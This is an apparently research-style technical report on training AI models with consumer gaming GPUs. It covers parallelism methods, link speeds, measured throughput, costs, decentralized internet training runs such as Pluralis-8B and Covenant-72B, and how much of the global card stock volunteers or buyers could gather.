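Developers divide training among cards in three main ways, which they often combine. In data parallelism, every card holds a full copy of the model and processes different text. The cards average their gradients once per training step, so the copies stay identical. In tensor parallelism, each card holds a slice of every weight matrix, and the cards combine their partial results several times in every layer. In pipeline parallelism, each card holds a block of consecutive layers and passes its output to the next card.

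Data-parallel traffic depends on the size of the model. Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The Life of a Token*, calculate the size of the gradients as the number of parameters times the bytes per number. To average them, the cards usually form a ring. With eight cards, each one cuts its gradients into eight pieces. In seven rounds, every card passes a piece to its neighbor and adds the piece it receives to its own, until each card holds the complete sum for one piece. Seven more rounds spread these sums around the ring. For p cards:

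data sent per card per step = 2 × (p − 1) ÷ p × size of the gradients

With many cards, each card sends about twice the size of the gradients per step, the figure *ZeRO* gives. A model with 7 billion parameters has 14 GB of gradients at 16 bits, so each card sends about 28 GB per step.

The H100 has NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs, which carries 900 GB per second according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). That figure is the total for both directions, so a card can send 450 GB per second, and the exchange takes 0.06 seconds. An RTX 4090 has only PCIe 4.0, the ordinary slot connection in a PC, which carries 32 GB per second each way, so the same exchange takes 0.9 seconds.

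That delay is small if the cards calculate for a long time between exchanges. The four RTX 4090s that Schultheis and Alistarh tested took about 30 seconds to process 500,000 tokens with a 7-billion-parameter model, so a 0.9-second exchange would add only 3 percent. Much of the exchange can happen while the cards are calculating. But if 96 cards shared the same 500,000 tokens, each would calculate for only a little over a second, and the exchange would take almost as long.

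Tensor parallelism requires far more traffic than pipeline parallelism. *ATP* (2023) counts four exchanges per layer in each step, and *Demystifying the Communication Characteristics for Distributed Transformer Models* (2024) counts six when the software recalculates activations to save memory. The cards can't continue until each exchange finishes. Pipeline parallelism sends the same kind of data, but only at the boundary between two cards, once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass.

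The table compares the methods for a 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers, 4,096 numbers per token in each layer, and 500,000 tokens per step. It assumes 16-bit numbers, four exchanges per layer for tensor parallelism, and the factor of two for many cards.

| Method | Sent per card per step | Time over PCIe 4.0 | Time over the H100's NVLink |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data parallelism | 28 GB | 0.9 seconds | 0.06 seconds |
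| Tensor parallelism | 1,050 GB | 33 seconds | 2.3 seconds |
| Pipeline parallelism | 8 GB | 0.3 seconds | 0.02 seconds |

Tensor parallelism over PCIe would roughly double the time per step. It works poorly even for inference, which involves no gradients. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found that adding a second card made a model run only 1.14 to 1.57 times as fast.

The main cost of pipeline parallelism is idle time, because the last card has nothing to do until the first piece of text has passed through all the others. If a pipeline has S stages and the software divides each step's text into M pieces, the idle share is:

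(S − 1) ÷ (M + S − 1)

In a four-stage pipeline, the cards are idle 27 percent of the time if each batch is split into 8 pieces and 9 percent if it is split into 32. Real pipelines lose more time because some stages take longer than others.

### What gaming cards lack

The RTX 3090 (2020) and RTX 3090 Ti (2022) were the last GeForce cards with an NVLink connector, which could only join cards in pairs. NVLink made little difference to light fine-tuning. *Dissecting the Runtime Performance of the Training, Fine-tuning, and Inference* (2023) measured a gain of 4 percent with LoRA adapters and 18 percent with QLoRA on RTX 3090s. Cards training an adapter exchange gradients only for its few weights, so a faster link saves little time.

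Recent gaming cards can't send data directly to each other with Nvidia's standard driver. The data has to pass through the computer's main memory, which takes two copies instead of one. *Puro-2B* measured the effect on servers with eight RTX 5090s each, which use PCIe 5.0 connections that carry 64 GB per second each way. A card could send 31.5 GB per second with the standard driver and 56 GB per second with a modified version of Nvidia's open-source driver. The modification also cut the delay before each transfer from 14.3 to 0.4 microseconds.

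Exchanges among all eight cards ran more slowly, at 14.75 GB per second with the standard driver and 27.3 with the modified one. With the standard driver, then, even PCIe 5.0 doesn't reach the theoretical speed of PCIe 4.0. At these speeds, averaging the gradients of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 1.7 seconds with the standard driver and 0.9 with the modified one. Another modification let the cards send data directly over the network between servers, which raised the speed of exchanges among 24 cards from 8.9 to 19.9 GB per second. The researchers withheld the details of this modification because of Nvidia's license terms. Both restrictions appear to come from Nvidia's software rather than the hardware, so a skilled owner can remove them, but without Nvidia's support.

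Most GeForce cards also lack error-correcting memory, which detects and repairs bits that flip by accident. Nvidia lets owners enable it on a few high-end cards, such as the RTX 4090. Training tolerates many small errors, but a flipped bit in the wrong place can make a weight enormous and ruin the training run.

Gaming cards don't fit well in servers either. Many high-end models take up three or more slots, and their fans blow hot air around the case. Data-center cards are usually slimmer and are cooled by strong server fans that push air straight through them. IAPS also lists limited support and warranty coverage as problems, since the GeForce driver license forbids data-center use. It considers all of these problems manageable with enough engineering. Chinese workshops already rebuild gaming cards to fit servers.

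### Measured training speeds

The table shows results from *LLMQ*, by Schultheis and Alistarh, and from *Puro-2B*. All the runs did most of their arithmetic in 8 bits. The L40S is a data-center card without NVLink.

| Cards | Model size | Tokens per step | Tokens per second | MFU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 × RTX 4090 | 7 billion | 500,000 | 16,500 | 58% |
| 4 × L40S | 7 billion | 500,000 | 21,000 | 34% |
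| 4 × RTX 4090 | 32 billion | 500,000 | 3,400 | 51% |
| 4 × L40S | 32 billion | 500,000 | 4,200 | 29% |
| 24 × RTX 5090 | 2 billion | 6.3 million | 487,000 | 73% |
| 96 × RTX 5090 | 2 billion | 6.3 million | 1,550,000 | 59% |

The four RTX 4090s trained the 7-billion-parameter model 3.8 times as fast as one card did. To achieve this, Schultheis and Alistarh replaced Nvidia's standard communication library with direct memory copies, which raised the training speed of a 14-billion-parameter model on these cards from 4,300 to 7,800 tokens per second. On the L40S cards, which can exchange data directly, the same change raised the speed only from 9,500 to 9,900.

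The high MFU figures should be read with care because, like the single-card figures, they are based on the halved peak for 32-bit accumulation. The L40S figures look worse than they should, since those cards reached only three quarters of their official peak even in a simple multiplication test, probably because of heat or power limits. A card with slower arithmetic can also have a higher MFU because it spends less of its time waiting for data. The RTX 5060 Ti, which has a third of the RTX 4090's speed but the same connection to main memory, reached 70 percent on a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 61 percent for a single RTX 4090.

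*Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared eight RTX 4090s with eight A800s, a version of Nvidia's A100 made for China with slower links. The RoundPipe program keeps the model in main memory and hands each group of layers to the next card in turn, so no card is tied to one slow part of the model. When fine-tuning models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, it was 1.48 to 2.16 times as fast as the best earlier software for gaming cards. The RTX 4090s reached at least 76 percent of the speed of existing A800 systems.

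But the A800s in that comparison ran older software. The new program also made them up to 1.47 times as fast on large models, so with the same software on both, the RTX 4090s might reach only about half the A800s' speed. That is close to the ratio of the chips' 16-bit peaks, 165 to 312 trillion operations per second. The improvement since 2023 is still large, since RTX 4090s had only a fifth of the A800s' speed with LoRA in the older adapter tests.

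None of these tests included the H100, so estimating how many gaming cards equal one H100 requires an assumption about the H100's speed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a target MFU of above 40 percent. An H100 at 40 percent of its 16-bit peak does 396 trillion useful operations per second. If 8-bit arithmetic made it 1.36 times as fast, the gain *Puro-2B* reports for the RTX 5090, it would do about 540 trillion.

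In the 24-card run, each RTX 5090 performed 238 trillion operations per second, or 0.44 of an H100 at 40 percent MFU, which is close to its rating of 0.42 H100e. The four RTX 4090s together performed about 710 trillion, or 1.3 H100s, which matches their combined rating. Higher MFU therefore seems to make up for the halved peak, so the raw total of 21 million H100e may be a better guide to training small models than the lower total of 11 or 12 million. But an H100 would probably exceed 40 percent when training a small model. If it reached 55 percent, an RTX 5090 would be worth about 0.32 of an H100.

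### Which workloads lose the least

Small models are affected least because each card, or a pair of cards, can hold the whole model. *Quartet II* reports that a single RTX 5090 reached an MFU of 92 percent in 16-bit arithmetic while training a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Small models also don't need many cards. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) estimates that four GPUs can train the language model Pythia-1B in 18 days, or 72 GPU-days. The original run used 64 GPUs for three days, or 192 GPU-days. Schultheis and Alistarh estimate that four RTX 4090s could train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens in about five weeks.

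Many image models are small enough too. In the *Asuka-FM* test, an RTX 4090 reached an MFU of 51 percent and the older A40 data-center card reached 27 percent. The A40 figure appears to use the RTX 4090's peak by mistake, and would be about 30 percent with the A40's own peak.

Generating samples for reinforcement learning suits gaming cards even better, as long as the model fits on one card. The model writes many answers, a program or another model scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Writing the answers often takes most of the computing time, and each card can do it alone, needing only a new copy of the weights from time to time. That copy is 14 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. The answers each card sends back are text and take up very little space.

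Training gradually becomes less efficient as cards are added, even for a small model. In *Puro-2B*, quadrupling the cards from 24 to 96 made training only 3.2 times as fast. The number of tokens per step stayed the same, so each card had less to calculate between exchanges with the others. Using more tokens per step would give each card more work, but beyond some point larger steps add little to what the model learns.

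That limit matters most for large models. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) notes that GPT-3 trained with 1,536 text sequences per step. The model has 175 billion parameters in 96 layers. At 16 bytes per parameter, one layer needs 29 GB and barely fits on an RTX 5090. With one layer per card, 1,536 cards would form 16 pipelines of 96 cards, each handling 96 sequences per step. By the formula for idle time, the cards would be idle for half of the step.

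H100s can avoid most of this by using tensor parallelism within each server. If each group of eight H100s holds 12 layers and splits every layer among its eight cards, 1,536 H100s form 24 pipelines with only eight stages each. Each pipeline handles 64 sequences, and the idle share falls to 10 percent. Better schedules and the larger steps of newer models would help both gaming cards and H100s.

Another way to train a large model is to divide its weights among the cards and collect each layer's weights whenever a card needs them. This also strains the links. Luo and colleagues cite an earlier study in which communication took about 70 percent of the training time on gaming cards. Mixture-of-experts models add more traffic if their blocks of weights are on different cards, since each token's data must be sent to the cards that hold the blocks it uses. IAPS estimates that data-center GPUs are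 about three times as fast as gaming cards for large models overall. None of the tests here used more than 96 gaming cards, so any estimate for thousands of them is an extrapolation.

### Cost per unit of useful work

Gaming cards are much cheaper to buy, but the cost of electricity and servers offsets much of the saving. The calculation below covers five years of continuous use and assumes electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and $2,500 for each card's share of the server and network. The purchase prices come from Schultheis and Alistarh, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar price of $25,000 to $30,000 for an H100. The useful speeds are for 16-bit training, at the 69 percent MFU measured on four RTX 4090s and an assumed 40 percent for the H100.

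| | RTX 4090 | H100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purchase price | $2,000 | $30,000 |
| Electricity | $1,970 | $3,070 |
| Share of server and network | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Total | $6,470 | $35,570 |
| Useful speed (trillion operations per second) | 114 | 396 |
| Cost per trillion operations per second | $57 | $90 |

The RTX 4090 gives 4.3 times as much useful speed per dollar as the H100 when only the purchase price is counted. Adding electricity reduces this to 2.4 times, and adding the server and network reduces it to 1.6 times. An H100 server probably costs more per card than the table assumes, which would make the RTX 4090's advantage somewhat larger.

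*Puro-2B* claims a larger advantage. Its best model cost about $6,900 to train, and the paper calculates that an RTX 5090 provides about 2.7 times as much peak speed per dollar as an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. But it compares the cost of owning an RTX 5090, $0.31 per hour for hardware and electricity over five years, with the $4 per hour that a cloud company charges to rent an H200. An H100 bought for $30,000 and used for five years would cost $0.68 per hour. Adding the full $0.31 for electricity and the server brings this to about $1. At that price, the H100 provides 1.5 times as much 16-bit peak speed per dollar as the RTX 5090. The RTX 5090 leads only in useful speed per dollar, by a factor of about 1.4, and only if the H100 does no better than the 540 trillion operations per second assumed above.

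H100s need much less power and space than RTX 4090s for the same training. Matching 1,000 H100s in 16-bit training would take about 3,500 RTX 4090s, which would draw 1.6 megawatts, compared with 0.7 for the H100s. At eight cards per server, the RTX 4090s would fill about 430 servers and the H100s 125. For a company that can't get enough electricity for a new data center, the extra power draw may matter more than the price of the cards.

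More cards also mean more failures. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. A cluster of RTX 4090s with the same useful speed would have 3.5 times as many cards, so even if each were as reliable as an H100, the run would be interrupted about once an hour. It is unclear how often gaming cards fail when they run continuously in servers. Small clusters can mostly ignore the problem. At Meta's rate, 96 cards would have one interruption about every 22 days, and the *Puro-2B* run took less than 18 days.

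## Training over the internet on scattered cards

Gaming cards in different homes can train a language model together, but only if they exchange far less data than cards in one building do. To average the gradients of a 7-billion-parameter model, each card sends about 28 GB at every training step. A home connection with an upload speed of 100 megabits per second would take about 37 minutes to send that much. Training on 140 billion tokens at 500,000 tokens per step takes 280,000 steps, so the uploads alone would take about 20 years.

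Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) assumes uploads of 60 megabits per second, which is faster than many home connections. At that speed, a model the size of DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion parameters, would take about 5,000 years to train. Developers have found ways to cut the traffic by factors of hundreds or thousands. Several groups have trained models with billions of parameters over the internet, though most of them used data-center GPUs.

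### Many local steps between exchanges

The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, had participants exchange data once every few hundred steps instead of at every step:

1. Every participant starts with the same weights.
2. Each one trains its own copy on different text for, say, 500 ordinary steps, without contacting the others.
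3. Each one subtracts its new weights from the starting weights. The difference sums up all 500 steps.
4. The participants average these differences.
5. A second optimizer applies the average to the starting weights, also taking into account the direction of earlier updates. Everyone continues from the result.

With 500 local steps between exchanges, traffic falls by a factor of 500. Suppose an RTX 4090 trains a 7-billion-parameter model at 4,300 tokens per second, the speed Schultheis and Alistarh measured, with 65,000 tokens in each local step. It works for about 2.1 hours before sharing an update. If the exchange still takes 37 minutes, the card is idle for a little over a fifth of the time.

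However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, and an average of several diverging models learns less than one model that has seen all the text in order. Douillard and colleagues found no loss of performance with eight participants, while Epoch AI describes the loss as small. The loss grows with the number of participants. Using results from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Epoch AI calculates that going from one participant to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. If every further eightfold increase causes the same proportional loss, 10,000 participants would need six times the compute of an ordinary run, although this estimate extrapolates far beyond eight participants.

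In plain DiLoCo, every participant must hold the whole model. Each local step updates every weight, so each participant needs all the weights, gradients and optimizer averages, plus a copy of the starting weights. Sending updates less often doesn't reduce these requirements. A gaming PC can train a 7-billion-parameter model by also using main memory, and Schultheis and Alistarh needed 54 GB of it. At the same ratio, a 72-billion-parameter model would need about 550 GB.

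### Compressing the updates

Participants can also make each update smaller. Rounding its numbers from 32 bits to 8 shrinks it by a factor of four, and rounding to 4 bits by a factor of eight. Sending only the largest changes shrinks it much more.

SparseLoCo, the method in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), combines both ideas with local steps. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, give the settings for a large run. The software cuts each weight matrix into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change takes 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, so a block takes:

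64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits, instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072

The software sends only part of each update, which shrinks the upload by a factor of 146. For a 7-billion-parameter model, that leaves about 190 MB, which takes 15 seconds to upload at 100 megabits per second. The software stores the rest and adds it to the next update, a technique called error feedback, so small changes in a consistent direction are eventually sent.

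Nous Research, which develops open models, found that the size of each transmitted value carried almost no useful information. The company's *Democratizing AI* reports that sending only each value's sign cut the traffic by a further factor of more than three.

Downloads are a bigger problem for SparseLoCo with gaming cards, because each participant fetches everyone else's update. With 20 participants and a 7-billion-parameter model, that is 3.6 GB per exchange. With 1,000 participants, it is about 190 GB, which takes 51 minutes at 500 megabits per second. A central server could add up the updates first, which would limit the download to the size of the model, but someone would have to run the server.

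*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) describes a method in which participants share one part of the model at a time and keep training while the data travels. Epoch AI estimates that this, together with local steps and 4-bit updates, cuts the required bandwidth by a factor of 100 compared with ordinary data parallelism.

### Splitting the model across small cards

With pipeline parallelism, no single card has to hold the whole model, but the cards have to pass activations to each other for every piece of text. They can't save these up for hours, as they can with weight updates.

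Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe the largest public attempt. Their company, Pluralis Research, trained Pluralis-8B, which passes 5,120 numbers per token from one layer to the next. For a text of 4,096 tokens, these activations total 671 megabits at each boundary between cards and take almost 7 seconds to send on a 100-megabit-per-second upload line. The backward pass sends the same amount again.

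*ResBM* (2026) calls compressing activations "fundamentally more difficult" than compressing gradients. A likely reason is that error feedback can't help with activations. It works for gradients because whatever compression drops from one update can be added to the next, but the next card in a pipeline needs the current text's activations immediately and computes all its results from them.

Pluralis changed the model so that cards send each other less data. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running list of numbers for each token. Pluralis made every layer build its output from the same set of about 51 fixed patterns. For each token, a card then sends only how much of each pattern to use, which takes about 51 numbers instead of 5,120, and the next card can reconstruct the full list exactly.

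The transfer loses no information, but the restricted design limits what the model can represent. Pluralis-8B has 8.6 billion trainable parameters, while an unrestricted model of the same shape would have about 12 billion. Avraham and colleagues compared its training loss with that of a data-center run and found the data-center run only slightly better. But that run used the same restricted design and covered fewer than half as many steps, so the comparison measures the effect of unreliable home connections, not of compression. Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs*, combined a similar compression with SparseLoCo and found that model quality fell modestly in models of up to 1 billion parameters. It fell less when they compressed only the copies of the model that needed it.

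Several cards each hold a copy of the same stage, and these copies also have to stay in sync. Every 20 steps, Pluralis averaged 5 percent of the weights across the copies in the background, so each weight was averaged once every 400 steps.

Larger models suit this method better because doubling a model's width doubles the activations that the cards send but quadruples the arithmetic they do between transfers.

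### The main runs and their hardware

Low-communication training does not require gaming cards. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that spread a training run over several data centers from communities that train over the internet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines an extreme example of the company approach, a 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites.

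The community runs have mostly used data-center chips too. The table covers pretraining runs. Where the developers give no total, the training FLOP figure is based on six operations per parameter per token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | Participants | Hardware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 nodes, approved only | Up to 112 H100s |
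| Consilience 40B (Nous Research) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved only, number unclear | Probably data-center GPUs |
| Covenant-72B (Templar) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Up to 20 at once, at least 70 in all, open to anyone | At least 8 B200s each |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | About 60 at once, 330 nodes in all, open to anyone who met the requirements | Mostly gaming and workstation cards |

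INTELLECT-1 used DiLoCo with 100 local steps and 8-bit updates. Its nodes trained for about 38 minutes and then spent 8.3 minutes exchanging data, so they were training 82 percent of the time.

Consilience 40B ran on Psyche, Nous Research's network for distributed training. Each node had to hold the whole model, which takes 640 GB at 16 bytes per parameter, so the hardware was probably servers with several data-center GPUs. The model was weak. Lidin and colleagues measured its score at 24.2 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 25 percent. Nous Research described the run in *The Next Phase of Psyche* mainly as a demonstration that internet training works at that size, and moved on to training several new models.

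Psyche has done better with existing models. Nous Research further trained its Hermes 4.3 model on 24 Psyche nodes at 144,000 tokens per second, with communication running alongside computation so that it added no delay. The company also trained a version in the ordinary way and says the Psyche version scored higher on a set of tests. The higher score is probably due to luck or a difference in settings, because slow links should not improve a model.

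Covenant-72B is the strongest of the four. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6 percent of Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on almost twice as much text but dates from 2023. Clark (2026) judged in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned now.

Anyone could join the Covenant-72B run, so Templar had to guard against participants who sent useless updates to collect a reward. Its software, Gauntlet, tests an update by measuring how much it improves the model on a small sample of text. It also compares how much the update helps on the participant's assigned text and on other text. If the update helps more on the other text, the participant has probably copied someone else's work and gets a negative score.

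However, each participant needed eight B200s to join. At its largest, the run had at least 160 of these chips, which together had about the same peak 8-bit speed as 1,100 RTX 4090s.

The connections were probably faster than home lines as well. Lidin and colleagues report that each exchange took 70 seconds, with downloads of at most 500 megabits per second. With their compression settings, an update for the whole model is about 2 GB, so downloading 19 of them at that speed would take 10 minutes rather than 70 seconds. The limit may have applied to each GPU rather than each participant.

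### The run that did use gaming cards

The Pluralis-8B training run lasted 40 days in May and June 2026. The company allowed only gaming cards, workstation cards and the L40S data-center card. RTX 4090s and RTX 5090s made up 55 percent of the 330 contributor nodes, workstation cards 23 percent and L40S cards 22 percent. By the end, the L40S was the most common card, and the RTX 4090's share had fallen from about 32 percent to 9 percent.

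Few of these machines could have been ordinary gaming PCs. Each needed at least 80 GB of main memory, a card with at least 24 GB of its own memory, and a download speed of at least 200 megabits per second. The median machine had 504 GB of main memory, many times what most gaming PCs have. Many contributors were probably running servers or rented machines with gaming cards.

Pluralis also supplied much of the computing power itself. It ran the first and last stages of the model alone and had four machines in each of the five stages in between. Each of its cards in the first and last stages had a peak speed that works out at 504 trillion operations per second, the same as an RTX PRO 6000. If its other cards were the same, Pluralis provided about 56 percent of the combined speed, and the roughly 60 outside cards provided the rest.

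Together the cards reached a model FLOP utilization (MFU) of 24 percent, and Avraham and colleagues put the network's efficiency at 63 percent of an H100 cluster's. The whole network did as much useful computation per second as about 24 H100s at 40 percent utilization, or three eight-GPU servers.

The run continued as contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times. When many left at once around step 40,000, the loss rose briefly and recovered within a few thousand steps. The developers solved the problem of unreliable participants at this scale, but partly by keeping their number low. They decided against adding cards to the slowest stage because more copies of it would have been more likely to diverge.

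### Epoch AI's forecast

Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that training frontier models over the internet is technically feasible, but that nobody is likely to gather enough compute to do it this decade. The largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth as much compute as frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. The compute used in these runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold a year at the frontier. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in five and a half years.

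The runs of 2026 do not fit a growth rate of 20-fold a year. Epoch AI put the largest runs at up to 6 × 10^23 operations, and Covenant-72B, announced in March 2026, is within that range. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a post on a cryptocurrency blog, describes plans for a trillion-parameter model on the same network, although the company behind Covenant-72B has left it. At 20 tokens per parameter, a dense model of this size would take 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which would have taken the Covenant-72B participants almost 50 years. A mixture-of-experts model would need far fewer operations.

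Epoch AI's estimate of Templar's current speed also looks too high. The estimate is 9 × 10^17 useful operations per second, about 1/300 the speed of a frontier data center. But the batch sizes and round times in Lidin and colleagues' paper imply 186,000 tokens per second at full participation, or 8 × 10^16 operations per second, which would make the data center about 3,700 times as fast as Templar.

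The gap is even wider for gaming cards. Pluralis-8B is the run that came closest to using ordinary people's hardware. It took about a twentieth of the compute at the top of Epoch AI's range, which makes it about 20,000 times smaller than a frontier run.

The technical argument doesn't apply easily to gaming cards either. Starting from INTELLECT-1, Epoch AI calculates that stronger compression would allow a model eight times as large, with 64 times the training compute. Each participant would have to hold an 80-billion-parameter model, which takes 1.3 TB at 16 bytes per parameter. A server with eight recent data-center GPUs has enough memory for this, but a gaming PC doesn't. Gaming cards would have to split the model between them in a pipeline, a method with a much shorter track record at scale.

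The penalty also grows with the number of participants. A server with eight H100s has the same peak speed as 24 RTX 4090s. By the same extrapolation, replacing 10,000 such servers with 240,000 separate gaming PCs would raise the DiLoCo penalty from 6-fold to about 11-fold. Grouping the PCs into pipelines would avoid some of this increase, because the penalty depends on the number of complete copies of the model, not the number of PCs.

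However, Epoch AI's estimate of 15.7 million H100e of available hardware is too low for this purpose because it covers only dedicated AI accelerators. Consumer cards would add another 21 million H100e in raw speed.

The Pluralis run gives a rough idea of how many cards a large run would need. It used about 104 cards, each doing some 93 trillion useful operations per second. At that rate, GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 operations would take 25,000 cards 100 days. A run 1,000 times the size of Covenant-72B would take about 600,000 cards for the same time, before any penalty for drift. If each card held as large a piece of the model as in Pluralis-8B, a trillion-parameter model would need about 800 stages, with 740 copies of each, compared with about 16 copies in the Pluralis run. The cards needed are a small part of the stock, so the harder technical problem is keeping that many copies in agreement.

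### Reinforcement learning over slow links

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread over the internet than pretraining, because the machines that generate sample answers work independently and send back only text. An RTX 4090 running a 27-billion-parameter model at 290 tokens per second produces about 9 kilobits per second, less than a ten-thousandth of a 100-megabit line's capacity.

The larger transfer is the new weights, which each machine has to download after training steps. Home connections are usually faster for downloads than for uploads. The weights can also arrive late, because in asynchronous reinforcement learning machines keep generating answers with old weights, often two to five steps behind, while the new ones download. In pipelined pretraining, late transfers hold up the work because each card has to wait for the previous card's activations.

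The download can also be much smaller than the model. *Covenant AI's TGIF Recap* reports that the company cut each transfer from 14 GB to about 108 MB by sending patches instead of the full weights. On a 100-megabit line, this reduces the download time from about 19 minutes to 9 seconds. The recap was published by TAO Daily, a site that covers the cryptocurrency network behind Templar. The company says the machines still end up with exactly the same weights, but nobody else seems to have checked this claim.

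Prime Intellect tried distributed reinforcement learning in 2025 with INTELLECT-2. Training started from QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters, and volunteers' machines generated the answers. Anyone was invited to contribute, with mixed types of hardware, and Epoch AI counts more than 800 nodes. The software discarded groups of answers that had all scored the same, since the model can't learn from them, which meant more answers were needed. Generating answers used four times as much compute as updating the weights, so about four fifths of the work could run on scattered machines, while the rest stayed on a training cluster.

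Nous Research's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* calls this kind of work "the perfect place for consumer GPUs," but that is true only for models that fit in a card's memory. At 16 bits, the weights of QwQ-32B take 64 GB, twice the memory of an RTX 5090, so a contributor needed several gaming cards or a single card with more memory. Compressing the weights to 4 bits would fit the model on a 24 GB card, but the answers would come from a slightly different model than the one in training, which can make the learning less stable. Contributors could also split the model across homes, as Prime Intellect did when generating training data for SYNTHETIC-2, but this brings back the delays of a pipeline.

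Prime Intellect ran its next and larger project, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting.

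## How much of the stock anyone could gather

Ethereum mining used about 17 million graphics cards at its peak, equal to 5 or 6 percent of the consumer GPUs in use today. Folding@home, the best-known volunteer computing project, reached about 280,000 GPUs in 2020, or roughly 0.1 percent of today's stock. The raw total of 21 million H100e is therefore far more than any buyer, renter, volunteer project or government is likely to use.

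| Way of gathering cards | Cards | Share of 310 million | Peak speed (H100e) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volunteers, on the scale of Folding@home | 280,000 | 0.09% | 19,000 |
| Payment, on the scale of Ethereum mining | 17 million | 5.5% | 1.2 million |
| Purchase of a million RTX 4090s | 1 million | 0.3% | 334,000 |

In the table, each volunteer's or miner's card counts as 0.068 H100e, today's average. For comparison, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025.

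### When a home card is free

Availability is the share of the time that a card is switched on, idle and open to someone else's AI workload. For cards with many different owners, the average is:

average availability = share of owners who agree × share of the time their cards are switched on, idle and online

If a gaming PC is on for 30 hours a week and its owner plays for 10 of them, its card is on and idle for 20 of the week's 168 hours, or 12 percent. The world's cards would then supply an average of 2.5 million H100e if every owner agreed to lend theirs, and 25,000 if one in a hundred did. If owners left their PCs on day and night, the cards would be idle for 94 percent of the week, and one owner in a hundred would supply about 200,000 H100e. The hours are guesses, but the share of owners who would agree is far more uncertain and matters more.

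Leaving a PC on also costs money. A PC with an RTX 3060 draws about 270 watts at full load, assuming 100 watts for everything except the card. At 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly what American households pay, it costs 4.6 cents an hour to run, or $400 a year. A PC with an RTX 4090 costs about twice as much to run but is more than six times as fast.

Electricity costs about 90 cents per H100e-hour for the RTX 3060 and 28 cents for the RTX 4090. The total cost of owning and running an H100 averages about $1 an hour over five years. A renter who has to cover household electricity therefore saves almost nothing by using an RTX 3060, even before paying its owner. At 40 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly the German price, the RTX 3060's electricity alone costs $2.10 per H100e-hour. Slow cards are worth gathering mainly if their owners donate the power.

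Laptops are even harder to borrow, because they run hot under constant load and their owners carry them around. Greg Bowman, who runs Folding@home, told IPS News that the number of volunteers fell before 2020 as people moved to laptops, although total computing power rose because the remaining machines were faster.

### Volunteers in 2020

Folding@home has simulated the movements of proteins on volunteers' computers since 2000. Its software splits a long simulation into small, independent pieces called work units. A volunteer's machine downloads a unit, works on it for tens of minutes to a few days, and sends back the result. It doesn't need to communicate with other machines while it works, so slow home connections hardly matter.

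In early 2020 Folding@home turned to the virus that causes COVID-19. Volunteers added more than 400,000 devices within two weeks, according to the project's *2020 in review, and happy new year 2021!* The number of active devices rose from about 30,000 to more than a million in under three months, as Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues (2021) report in *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets*. They put the peak at about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million processor cores.

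Other counts from that spring are higher. In late March, Tom's Hardware's *Folding@Home Network Breaks the ExaFLOP Barrier In Fight Against Coronavirus* reported 435,563 GPUs, a figure from the project's statistics page. That page counted every device that had returned work in the previous 50 days, according to *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale* (Shilov, 2020). Zimmerman and colleagues counted only devices that took part within a three-day window, which comes closer to the number running at once.

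About 300 million consumer GPUs were probably in use at the time, assuming sales of 42 million boards a year, a mean life of six years and 50 million gaming laptops. Folding@home therefore reached about one GPU in 1,100, or one in 700 by the looser count. The share of household cards was lower because some machines belonged to institutions. Washington University School of Medicine lists the particle physics laboratory CERN and the Spanish football league La Liga among the contributors.

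Folding@home's servers struggled to hand out work fast enough, and Bowman told Communications of the ACM that some volunteers' computers sat idle for a time. An AI project that borrowed home PCs would need a similar system to distribute work, and the PCs would have to download large model weights.

### Folding@home's speed and decline

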